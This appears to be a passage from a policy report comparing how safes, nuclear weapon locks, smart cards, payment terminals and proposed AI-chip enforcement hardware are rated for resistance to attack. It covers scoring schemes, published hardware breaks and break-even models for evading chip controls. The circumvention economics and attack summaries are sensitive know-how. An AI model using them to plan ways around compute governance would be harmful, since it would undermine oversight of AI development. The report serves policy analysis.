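The European standard warns that real attacks are likely to take considerably longer than the test, depending on the criminal, the site and the tools available. Most burglars have no drawings and no spare safe to practise on. They have to carry their equipment in, set it up, replace what breaks and perhaps stop whenever a car passes. Net working time excludes nearly all of this, which makes the rating conservative for a guarded site. If an alarm goes off while the burglars are still unpacking, the guards have the rest of the unpacking time as well as the rated minutes.

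An attacker can also get in faster than the rating suggests by using a tool that the test excluded, such as the thermal lance that UL 608 does not cover, or by attacking a side that nobody tested. Gee and colleagues described how some of the more sophisticated European safe-crackers learned that good safes had a protective device behind the door and began coming in from other directions. Manufacturers responded by extending the protection to those sides. A larger crew can divide some of the work, and a gang that has bought the same model can practice on it beforehand.

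Insider knowledge shortens the time most. Somebody who knows the combination can open a TXTL-60X6 safe as quickly as its owner, so its 60 minutes of resistance to torches and explosives are irrelevant. Banks guard against this with a time lock, which keeps the door shut until a set hour even for people with the right combination. In the European tool test, the team may not pick or manipulate the lock, because a separate standard covers locks. The testers also remove time locks or turn them off before they start, so time locks do not affect the score.

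### How ratings become outdated

The federal specification for filing cabinets that hold classified papers went almost 18 years without a revision. In that time, according to Gee and colleagues, new equipment for opening safes and locks came onto the market, including types that government testers had previously ignored. The revised specification, AA-F-358G, included this equipment in the tests, raised the total weight of tools testers could use from 25 pounds to 150, and added the separate requirement for covert entry. Manufacturers had to change their materials and designs, and Gee and colleagues called the new barrier plates "almost impossible to penetrate".

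A vendor's summary, KL Security's *ISOO Notice 2021-01 GSA Black Label Phase Out*, makes the change look even larger, reporting that the requirement against surreptitious entry rose from 30 man-minutes to 20 man-hours, a 40-fold increase. But according to the DoD Lock Program, "surreptitious" entry included covert entry in products made before October 1990. The old 30 minutes therefore covered a wider range of attacks than the new 20 hours do, so comparing the two times overstates the improvement. For covert entry, which leaves traces only an inspector would find, the required time stayed at 30 minutes, but the cabinet had to withstand better equipment, an improvement the times alone don't show.

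The stronger cabinets were also harder to get into when somebody forgot the combination. A technician could open and repair one of the older drawers, but with the new barriers he had to destroy the drawer front, so the specification required replaceable fronts. Designers of nuclear locks face a far more serious version of this problem because of the always/never rule.

Containers with the older black approval labels stayed in service for decades after the government changed the test, and officials began a formal phase-out only in 2021. Under the DoD Lock Program's schedule, approval for the last classes of black-label cabinet ends in October 2028, almost 40 years after the tests became stricter. Officials extended the deadline for vault doors to October 2035. The label on an old cabinet mostly shows what it could withstand when it was new. The delay may still have been reasonable, because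 replacing thousands of heavy steel boxes is expensive and the buildings around them have guards and alarms.

Retesting can also reveal that a manufacturer's newer products are worse than its first sample. The GSA removed Fedsafes from its list of approved manufacturers in September 2017 after the company's Class 5 cabinet repeatedly produced inconsistent results in periodic re-evaluations. It did not revoke the approval of the cabinets that Fedsafes had already sold.

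Vault Structures reports that UL retests vault panels every seven years because tools and methods improve, but that the original generic vault of the 1970s, the baseline for the test, has never been retested. The company sells the newer panels, so it has an interest in that comparison. The European committee has also updated its tests, adding an optional gas-explosion test for cash-machine safes in 2012. It made the explosives test stricter as well. A safe now fails if the team can make the smaller opening too soon after the blast, whereas previously the team had to make the larger one.

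### Nuclear locks by the same standard

There is very little public evidence about permissive action links (PALs) compared with safes, vaults and combination locks. The best-documented figure, General Taylor's two to four hours, would be an impressive net working time for a safe, but no public source shows that it came from a timed test.

| Feature | Safes and vaults | Nuclear locks, from public sources | Does secrecy prevent it? |
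|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | Time, tools and opening | None; the government has a joint assessment procedure from 1981 | It prevents publishing the method, but not necessarily a time |
| Named attacker | Team size and tools; drawings in the European test | Partly, in Taylor's estimate and in Stein and Feaver's claim | No |
| Repeatable result | Another laboratory can attack another sample | Sandia's expert and the National Security Agency got different results from one switch | Only for outsiders |
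| Retesting | Periodic for some products | The Energy Department's 2026 order requires periodic reassessment | It hides the results, but does not stop the work |

Secrecy is a good reason not to publish a detailed test of a nuclear lock, because a list of the tools that worked and the part they were used on would be a set of instructions. It is a weaker reason for withholding every figure. The GSA publishes resistance times, in minutes and hours, for the cabinets that hold classified papers, which may well include papers on how to bypass a PAL. If a statement said only that a lock had resisted a cleared team with drawings for a certain number of days, a thief could not learn from it where to begin, although he might learn which type of weapon to steal. A host government could also learn roughly how long it needed to keep the Americans away.

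The repeatability problem is harder, and would remain even without secrecy. UL can repeat a test by buying another safe and destroying it, but a nuclear lock sits inside a weapon that few people are allowed to open. Testers also cannot attempt a nuclear explosion, the end point that matters, so they have to choose an earlier one, such as getting an arming signal past the lock, and argue that it is close enough. The departments could still have two teams attack the same design separately and compare their times, as the European standard encourages safe laboratories to do. The comparison would be worth making because Kane and the National Security Agency fared so differently.

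Another advantage of testing with drawings is that a safe will probably hold at least as long against attackers who haven't seen its plans as it did against testers who had. Some of the longest public estimates for PALs, such as Cheryl Rofer's weeks or months, depend on the attacker not knowing the design, and would shrink if he got the right document or a knowledgeable technician's help.

Even a complete test would not show how much delay is enough. For safes, insurers decide this by tying the value they will cover to the safe's grade. An annex to the Malaysian standard lists the amounts a British insurer might cover, apparently in thousands of euros: 9 for Grade 0, 146 for Grade V and 219 for Grade VI. If burglars sometimes open a Grade V safe, the insurer pays and raises its premiums. No premium could cover the loss if a stolen nuclear weapon exploded in a city, so officials cannot choose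 a PAL's rating by balancing the cost of a better lock against an occasional loss.

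## Secure chips and payment terminals scored by attack effort

Evaluators score a smart card's chip by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, samples and equipment an attack requires, and they call the total the attack potential. Timing only the final attack, as laboratories do with safes, would miss much of what protects the chip, because most of the effort goes into learning how to attack that kind of chip. A thief can also keep a stolen card at home and work on it for months without setting off an alarm.

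They do this under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of products. A laboratory tries to break the product, and a certification body decides whether it passes. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, set out the European rules for chips in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a February 2025 draft of version 2. Its web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists the final version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies. Slides issued in May 2026 by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, give the same thresholds as the draft.

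### How the points work

ENISA calls devising an attack and proving it on the product "identification", and repeating it on another unit "exploitation". Identification produces a script, a step-by-step description that someone else can follow, and evaluators assume that a different attacker receives the full script. ENISA acknowledges that this is a worst case, because rival criminal gangs would not necessarily share their methods.

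The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two phases. The smart-card industry wanted them separated because a card issuer's risk changes once someone publishes an attack script online. Evaluators score each phase with these points from the February 2025 text, then add the two scores.

| Factor | Level | Working out the attack | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
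| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive (limited to particular teams) | 4 | 3 |
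| | Critical (limited to teams who strictly need it) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (known to a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Specimens | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialized | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several kinds of bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Special test specimens | Public or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |
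| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

An expert can invent an attack or adapt a difficult one to a new target, while a proficient attacker follows an existing procedure and adjusts the settings as a manual describes. Equipment is standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialized up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. These limits apply to the price of each tool, not the whole attack. Special test specimens are chips whose developer has switched off some protections or revealed some secrets to speed up the evaluation. Using one adds points to the attack's score because a real attacker would have to steal it or persuade an insider to supply it.

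The total then determines the rating:

| Total points | Product resists attackers with potential up to |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

Time counts like any other factor in this score. Lengthening both phases from under an hour to over a month adds 13 points, the same as replacing a layman with experts in several fields. Equipment alone can add 15. A planner therefore cannot tell from a rating of High whether an attack takes a day or a year, and would have to look in the laboratory's report for a delay time.

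Even in these evaluations, the attack time may be an estimate. Testing a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months, and evaluators rarely attack a product for longer than that. They extrapolate the time for slower attacks, and ENISA allows the points for "over four months" only if measurements support them. The developer can challenge the scoring, and if the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides. The result is partly a negotiated judgement, but the reasons for it are written down.

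### Scoring an invented attack

Suppose a team of experts in several fields spends two months working out how to extract a key from a card. They use 12 specimens, a specialized workbench and a leaked document that the developer had classed as sensitive. Repeating the attack on another card takes them four days with the same equipment. If their instructions are good enough, a layman can also repeat it in four days.

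| Factor | Working it out | Carrying it out: experts | Carrying it out: layman with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Specimens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Subtotal | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Total for both phases | | 34 (High) | 28 (Moderate) |

Knowledge scores zero in the second phase because the script already contains what the attacker needs. The chip is identical in both versions, but the better instructions lower its score by six points and its rating from High to Moderate. ENISA expects the expertise and equipment scores to be roughly consistent, so an evaluator might doubt that a layman could run a specialized workbench. If the instructions also let him use standard equipment, the total falls to 26, which is still Moderate.

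If every card contains the same master key, an attacker who extracts it from one card has nothing left to do on the others, so evaluators give no points for carrying out the attack. The total is then 20 and the rating drops to Basic, although the attack was just as hard to discover.

### When an attack takes too long to be useful

An attack that cannot succeed in a useful time counts as "not practical" and automatically gets a High rating. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys work only in an online system, where the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss. An attacker who needs a week to extract those keys gets nothing of value. But if a card contains keys that the whole system shares, a year's work on it may still be worthwhile. Where no more specific time limit applies, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly how long issuers take to replace a generation of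 cards.

The comparison is again between delay and response time, but here the operator only has to notice the loss and cancel the keys, which is much easier than recovering a weapon. Nobody can cancel a stolen weapon's code remotely unless its lock was built to allow it.

Scarce specimens can also make an attack impractical. If a manufacturer makes *n* products, developing an attack becomes "not practical" at the lower of 2,000 specimens and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), with logarithms to base ten. The limit for carrying it out is the lower of 500 specimens and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). With 10,000 products, the limits are 588 and 153 specimens; with 100, they are 20 and 11. An attack that ruins a dozen specimens is a minor expense against bank cards but could be impossible against a nuclear lock, because there might not be a dozen to practise on.

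### Payment terminals

Card terminals in shops have to protect customers' PINs even if the shop's staff help the attacker. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (version 6.1, 2022) sets minimum scores for different attacks, and separate minimums for the part of each score that comes from carrying the attack out.

| What the attacker achieves | Minimum total | Minimum for carrying it out |
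|---|---|---|
| Access to unencrypted account data as the card is read | 16 | 8 |
| Changing the on-screen prompts to trick customers into revealing PINs | 18 | 9 |
| Tampering with the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Bugging the PIN keypad, or learning PINs from sound or other emissions | 26 | 13 |
| Extracting the keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |

The separate minimum for carrying out the attack prevents a terminal from passing just because the attack was hard to discover. If this table used the smart-card scale, the invented attack with a layman would have a high enough total for a PIN keypad, at 28 points, but its eight points for carrying out the attack would fall well short of the required 13. The council has its own scoring rules, however, so its 35 points cannot be compared directly with the 31 a smart card needs for a High rating.

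Besides requiring a set level of effort to attack, the terminal must disable itself as soon as it detects tampering and automatically erase its sensitive data.

Malone's *Just Published* (2025) announced version 7.0 of the rules in May 2025, with 59 changed requirements. One change lets a terminal keep some keys after tampering, if past messages stay safe when a key leaks and extracting the key destroys the component that uses it, so an attacker would have the key to a terminal that no longer works. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025), manufacturers could still get new approvals under version 6 until 30 June 2026, and those approvals do not expire until April 2032. Shops will therefore use terminals approved under the older rules for years.

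### One-off and per-device cost

The separate scores for discovery and repetition have a counterpart in money. Let *F* be the one-off cost of working out an attack, *c* the cost of repeating it on each device, and *n* the number of devices. The average cost per device is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million to discover and $500 to repeat on each device (both figures are invented). Defeating a fleet of 10,000 devices would then cost $6 million, or $600 per device.

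| Devices attacked | Share of discovery cost per device | Average cost per device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $600 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $510 |

If each defeated device is worth *v* to the attacker, the attack is profitable only when *n*(*v* − *c*) exceeds *F*. At $700 a device, he would have to defeat more than 5,000. But if a single device is worth $2 million to him, he can recover the whole discovery cost from it and still profit. A high discovery cost therefore protects a large number of cheap devices only while attackers expect to reach few of them, and it may not protect one very valuable device at all.

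For a large fleet, making each repetition of an attack harder usually raises the average cost per device more than making the attack harder to discover. In the example, doubling the discovery cost raises the average from $600 to $700, while doubling the cost of each repetition raises it to $1,100. The owner could also buy ten different designs, with 1,000 devices of each, which would raise the average to $1,500 if each design needed its own $1 million discovery. However, ten designs might be harder to maintain, and a weakness in a part they all shared would undo most of the benefit.

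Delay also has two parts, discovery and repetition. If discovery takes three months and each repetition takes two hours, the attacker breaks the first device after about three months. The remaining 9,999 would take one person nearly 20,000 hours, or ten people about a working year. An owner who notices the first few losses may have time to replace most of the fleet, but the delay does not protect those first few devices.

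The same distinction applies to nuclear locks. A gang with one stolen weapon has to do all the work of finding a bypass and can use it only once. A host government that seized several dozen weapons of one type could ruin some while learning how to bypass the lock, then use what it learned on the rest.

### FIPS 140-3 requires features instead

FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for encryption hardware and software, has four levels. Each level adds protective features, but none sets a minimum attack time or score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved the standard in 2019 under the title *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*.

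For physical protection, Level 1 requires little more than production-grade components. Level 2 also requires features that reveal tampering, such as seals or coatings that show damage. At Level 3, the module must have a strong enclosure and erase its secret keys when someone opens a removable cover or door. At Level 4, it must detect penetration from any direction and erase the keys, and protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

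Feature requirements are easier to test consistently than attack effort. Two laboratories will usually agree on whether a seal is present and whether opening the lid erases the keys, but they might disagree about how many months an expert would need to reach the keys. But two Level 3 modules can both meet the requirements and still differ greatly in how hard it is to reach the keys without triggering the erasure. A seal also provides no protection unless somebody inspects it, and it cannot stop a thief who does not mind the owner finding out later.

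Under NIST's transition schedule, certificates for the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to stay active through 21 September 2026 and then move to a historical list, leaving FIPS 140-3 as the standard for new purchases. Agencies may still keep older modules in existing systems.

### Certified devices that researchers later defeated

A certificate shows what evaluators found with the methods they had, and they can miss exploitable flaws. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, by exploiting a flaw in a software library from the chip's maker, Infineon. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations.

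The attack required about €11,000 of equipment, physical access to the device and, for many accounts, a password. The attacker took measurements for a few minutes, then ran roughly a day of computation, which Roche thought could be shortened to less than an hour. This produced a working copy of the login key for an account. The victim might get the device back and notice nothing, so the attack was closer to surreptitious entry than to breaking open a safe. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced the Infineon library in newer models, but owners could not update the firmware on existing devices.

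Roche did much of his preparation on a different product that used the same Infineon library and gave him more freedom to experiment. ENISA's rules call such a product a "sibling" and require evaluators to consider whether an attacker could use one in place of a protected test specimen. Like the National Security Agency's two weeks with Sandia's switch, the 80 evaluations did not show that a successful attack was impossible.

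In an earlier case, almost all the cost was for repeated computation. Nemec and colleagues reported in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that another Infineon library, used in certified chips, generated weak encryption keys. Without touching the card, an attacker could recover a private key of a common length by spreading the work over many rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000. The same work would take up to about 140 years on a single processor core.

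Estonia had issued about 750,000 affected identity cards, and in November 2017 it suspended their certificates until the holders updated them. At $20,000 each, breaking every card would have cost $15 billion, so the cost of attacking each card separately protected most holders. It gave much less protection to a minister or banker whose signature was worth more than $20,000 to an attacker.

ENISA's scoring rules account for attacks becoming easier over time. Once a certification body judges a new method established, evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. They also have to revise the equipment categories as tools get cheaper. In a December 2025 regulation, the European Commission stated that a certification body should withdraw a certificate if a reassessment fails, and may issue a new one with a different scope. Replacing the chips already in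 people's wallets takes longer than withdrawing a certificate.

### Trusted execution in data centres

Many server processors offer trusted execution, which encrypts a customer's data in memory and is meant to keep it secret even from the company that runs the server. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that lets a remote customer check which software is running under this protection. Some proposals for AI chips rely on similar features.

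Two groups defeated these protections by adding inexpensive hardware to servers in their possession. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) used a device that cost about $50 against protections in Intel and AMD processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) attacked newer servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and in some cases extracted attestation-signing keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look protected to a customer, including one who wants to run an AI model on Nvidia's confidential-computing hardware.

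The prices cover only the equipment. Both groups were specialists who had spent a long time on research, so their one-off cost was far higher than $50 or $1,000. Publication reduced that cost for later attackers. Like the master key in the smart-card example, a stolen attestation key may also be useful well beyond the machine it came from until the manufacturer revokes it.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it therefore did not plan a fix. The reply accurately describes the products' stated threat model, and it is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards but worries about other tenants or malicious software. It is less reassuring for a customer who bought the protection because he did not trust the operator. The operator owns the server, employs the guards and can take the machine out of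 service for as long as the attack requires.

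## Proposed enforcement hardware for AI chips

Enforcement hardware means chips or enclosures that would make AI computation obey a rule even if whoever holds them objects. The chips are accelerators, the expensive processors that companies install by the thousand to train and run AI models. The hardware mainly has to stop the owner of the machine, an attacker that Intel and AMD left out of their threat model. Most of the designs exist only on paper, so the published costs of bypassing them are targets or guesses rather than test results.

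### What the hardware would enforce

The simplest rule for the hardware to enforce is that a chip needs a licence to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the licence is a signed digital message that permits a certain amount of use. A meter on the chip tracks use, for example by counting clock cycles, and once that amount is used up, the chip slows down or stops until a new licence arrives. Serial numbers tie each licence to one chip and prevent the owner from using the same licence twice. Intel already sells some processor features in roughly this way, under the name On Demand, but a customer who bypassed Intel's system would only avoid a fee.

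Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a signature only it can make. Light covers 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because internet traffic is slower and takes detours. Several servers can narrow down the area. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look further away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggested that regulators could then assume the worst. The check fails if the owner can read the chip's private key and copy it to another device, so even a system that only reports location needs protection against tampering.

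Other rules concern the work a chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed hardware that could cap the total computation used to train a model, or stop a model from leaving the device except in encrypted form. The hardware could also produce reports that outsiders can check. For instance, a developer might prove that it trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model.

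### An attacker who owns the chip

Chip designers have traditionally protected a user's secrets from other people. O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that with enforcement hardware, the users may be the attackers. They adopted earlier work by Onni Aarne and others that grouped attackers by motive and budget. Some would spend little and be very afraid of discovery, some would spend a lot but still want secrecy, and some would spend even more and not care who knew. A seal that reveals tampering would deter only the first two groups.

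An owner can also keep the chip in his own building for years, without guards or alarms, and buy another if he ruins it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald said that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cited an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. Buyers on that scale could afford a laboratory and plenty of chips to experiment on.

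### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each would control a minor but essential operation, such as sending data left or right.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever issues licences.
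3. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

Petrie chose a lock that closes by itself because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The main attacker he considers is a secret, non-state $1 billion project trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that openly attacks chips in its possession is a more ambitious aim.

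Old licences are of no use to an attacker unless a block happens to repeat an earlier random number. Petrie put the chance of a match at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, after five years of licences for a million chips. (His multiplication gives ten times too many old licences, which only makes the estimate more cautious.)

The large number of blocks is meant to make bypass harder. Petrie argued that an attacker, who usually needs to succeed only once, would have to defeat every block without damaging the circuits beside it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of opening a chip with *N* blocks is *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. For 10,000 blocks and a success rate of 99.9 per cent, that is about 1 in 22,000. The result depends heavily on the attacker's skill, however. An attacker who failed only once in 100,000 attempts would open about nine chips out of ten.

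The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. A shared flaw or a stolen signing key would defeat them all together, so Petrie suggested putting several different block designs on each chip and using separate keys for different batches. He was inconsistent about how many blocks an attacker must defeat, writing "every single security block" in one place and "the majority" in another. An attacker with a 99.9 per cent success rate against each block would almost certainly defeat a majority.

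Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) thought 40,000 transistors looked barely sufficient, because the makers of smart cards and payment terminals use extra circuitry to resist physical attacks. Petrie's figures support the criticism, since checking signatures takes about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors and leaves few for protection. But even if better protection tripled the size of every block, 10,000 of them would occupy only 1.5 per cent of the chip.

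Petrie analysed a design but reported no prototype or test results. His only time estimate is for a variant that uses no cryptography, in case somebody breaks the mathematics behind the signatures. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After five years and about 100 licences, an attacker who had saved every licence would know half the secret and would need about a year, at one guess per second, to forge the next licence. The paper gives no delay time for bypass.

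Petrie admitted that chip companies would need years to build the blocks into products, and that outsiders would have to investigate their design, manufacturing and keys before trusting the blocks. A faulty block could stop legitimate work. The chip also has to send out about ten kilobytes of random numbers to get its licences, which might worry operators who keep a data centre off the internet for security.

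### Enclosures that erase their secrets

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, places a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect and control the data going in and out. A single sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys the device needs to sign believable reports. It can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip, much as the disabling systems in nuclear weapons do. The designers kept this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

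They wanted the enclosure to resist "even highly-motivated nation states", which is a very high standard. In a companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explained that some uses need less protection. To verify claims about past use, it is enough that nobody can tamper with many devices undetected. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because an owner who has decided to break it openly won't mind leaving evidence, so the device must disable itself before the owner gets around the rule.

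Their cost figures are rough limits on the burden AI developers might accept, not a price for the hardware. They suggested a maximum cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent in typical scenarios, 5 per cent if regulations require it and 20 per cent with high-level support. For a $10 billion data centre, the limits would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their own timeline makes that date look unrealistic for hardware built into the chip. They estimated that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they finished the report, the new chips would have displaced the older ones between late 2028 and early 2033. Retrofitting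 existing accelerators would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added parts from the chip.

The designers were confident that some version would work, though they warned that early ones "may need to compromise on security". The enclosure must let heat out, and it must either allow maintenance or contain a system that keeps working when parts break. False alarms must be "rare", but no one could test that requirement without a specific number. Ansari thought a single enclosure would be easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Passing all the chip's data through a second processor might slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published work that addressed this slowdown.

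### Attackers in tiers

Ansari rated both designs as needing research and development, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Location checks that rely only on software and timing got a better rating, "near-term". Ansari cited an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for these checks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The review also proposed a standard that depends on the attacker.

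| Tier | Attacker | Likely approach | Standard for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Mostly software and firmware | Evasion costs more than compliance |
| 2 | Well-funded groups, not states, in permissive countries | Selective physical attacks with equipment they can buy | Evasion costs more than compliance |
| 3 | States with specialized semiconductor laboratories | Attacks on individual chips, or a weakness hidden in the design or during manufacture | Evasion leaves evidence that inspectors can detect |

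Ansari modelled the standard for states on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect cheating rather than make it impossible. This suits a treaty under which states declare their chips and admit inspectors, but not smuggled chips, because a government that hides them in an undeclared building will not let inspectors examine the seals. For those chips, the hardware has to make evasion expensive or disable itself.

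Ansari considers the worse danger from a state to be a hidden weakness affecting a whole production run. A state that managed this would pay a high one-off cost and almost nothing for each additional chip, so measuring protection by the laboratory hours needed to open one chip would greatly overstate it.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

Several authors accept hardware that could eventually be defeated, because a few unlocked chips are of little use. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that developers typically train frontier systems on a large number of chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s. A thief needs only one working nuclear weapon, but an owner who spends a month opening one accelerator gains almost nothing. A lock on AI chips could therefore fail a few hundred times and still be effective. Ansari made a similar argument about states, whose laboratories could open individual chips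 but could hardly work through thousands of them one by one.

This argument's weak point is the lack of evidence about what evasion would cost. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that regulators and companies would probably need strong evidence that circumvention is costly enough. Ansari collected several discouraging assessments. A RAND report found that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and it called for more research on devices in an adversary's possession. Other researchers rated on-chip mechanisms low on readiness because no functional prototypes existed. The cheap attacks on trusted execution also show that a commercial security feature can fall far short when the attacker has physical access to the server.

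Smart cards and payment terminals are better evidence that a device can resist the person holding it, but that evidence came from laboratories attacking real samples, and they have no flexHEG enclosure or chip full of security blocks to attack yet. AI accelerators also differ from bank cards in size and cooling requirements, so good results for cards would not settle whether an accelerator can resist its holder.

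The number of chips a dangerous project needs may fall too. Ansari noted that developers can reach a given level of performance with less computation each year. A lock that makes it too expensive to open 100,000 chips, but not 1,000, may protect well for a few years and then much less, even if the hardware doesn't change.

### The break-even point

As with cards and terminals, an attack has a one-off cost *F* and a cost *c* for each attempt. AI chips are expensive enough that the attacker must also count the ones he ruins. Let *P* be the price of a chip and *s* the share of attacked chips that survive in working order. An owner who wants *n* unrestricted chips then spends, for each one,

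*E* = *F*/*n* + *c*/*s* + *P*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The last term is the cost of replacing ruined chips. Evasion is profitable if *E* is less than *g*, the extra value of unrestricted use over the chip's life.

In an example with invented figures, a chip costs $30,000, developing the attack costs $50 million, each attempt costs $2,000 and 80 per cent of the chips survive. Opening 1,000 chips would cost $60,000 each, including the cost of replacing those destroyed, which is twice the price of a chip. The cost falls to $15,000 each for 10,000 chips and $10,500 each for 100,000.

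A licensed company might earn $45,000 from a chip within the rules and $60,000 without them, so it gains $15,000 per chip by evading them and breaks even at 10,000 chips. A smuggler cannot get a licence, so a chip earns him nothing unless he evades the rules. If he does, he gains $30,000 per chip after paying the $30,000 purchase price, and breaks even at 2,500 chips. If he has already bought the chips and cannot resell them, he has lost the purchase price either way and would pay up to $60,000 each to unlock them.

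| Change to the example | Company breaks even at | Smuggler breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 chips | 2,500 chips |
| Working out the attack costs $100 million | 20,000 chips | 5,000 chips |
| Each attempt costs $8,000 | Never | 4,000 chips |
| Half the attacked chips survive | Never | Never |
| 95 per cent of the attacked chips survive | About 4,400 chips | 1,900 chips |

Each attempt to open a chip's enclosure costs only $2,000, but if the enclosure ruined half the chips attacked, the attacker would lose one $30,000 chip for every chip he opened successfully. Evasion would then be unprofitable at any scale, which is a good economic argument for flexHEG's fuses. But attackers improve with practice, and if they raised the survival rate to 95 per cent, the enclosure would protect less than it did in the original example.

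Delay also reduces the smuggler's gain, because accelerators go out of date quickly. If a chip delivers its value evenly over four years and the attack takes one year to develop, chips the smuggler already holds lose a quarter of their $60,000 value. His gain per chip falls from $30,000 to $15,000, and his break-even point rises from 2,500 chips to 10,000. Chips he buys after that year lose no value to the delay, because the attack is already available.

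The risk of punishment also adds to the cost of a bypass. A 10 per cent chance of losing $50,000 per chip in fines and cancelled contracts adds an expected $5,000 per chip, enough to remove the company's gain however many chips it tampers with. Evidence of tampering, if somebody looks for it, can therefore deter a company that physical protection alone would not.

Petrie's main attacker doesn't fit this commercial calculation. A $1 billion budget spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 per chip, far more than either gain in the example, so the attacker must want something other than profit. For a state that wants a military capability, the break-even point in dollars may be too high to matter in practice. In that case, the hardware can only delay the attacker or use up so many chips that too few remain for the project.

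### Compared with nuclear locks

| | Nuclear weapons | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Guards and two-person teams, unless someone seizes the weapon | The owner, often the suspected attacker, for years |
| Number | Few enough for custodians to account for each one | More than 100,000 in Nvidia's tracking software alone |
| Harm if one lock fails | Possibly a city | Usually very little |
| Inspection | Custodians have regular access | Occasional site visits, and probably none after smuggling |
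| Response | Minutes for guards, perhaps weeks after a seizure by the host | Days to months, through expired licences, cancelled keys or prosecution |
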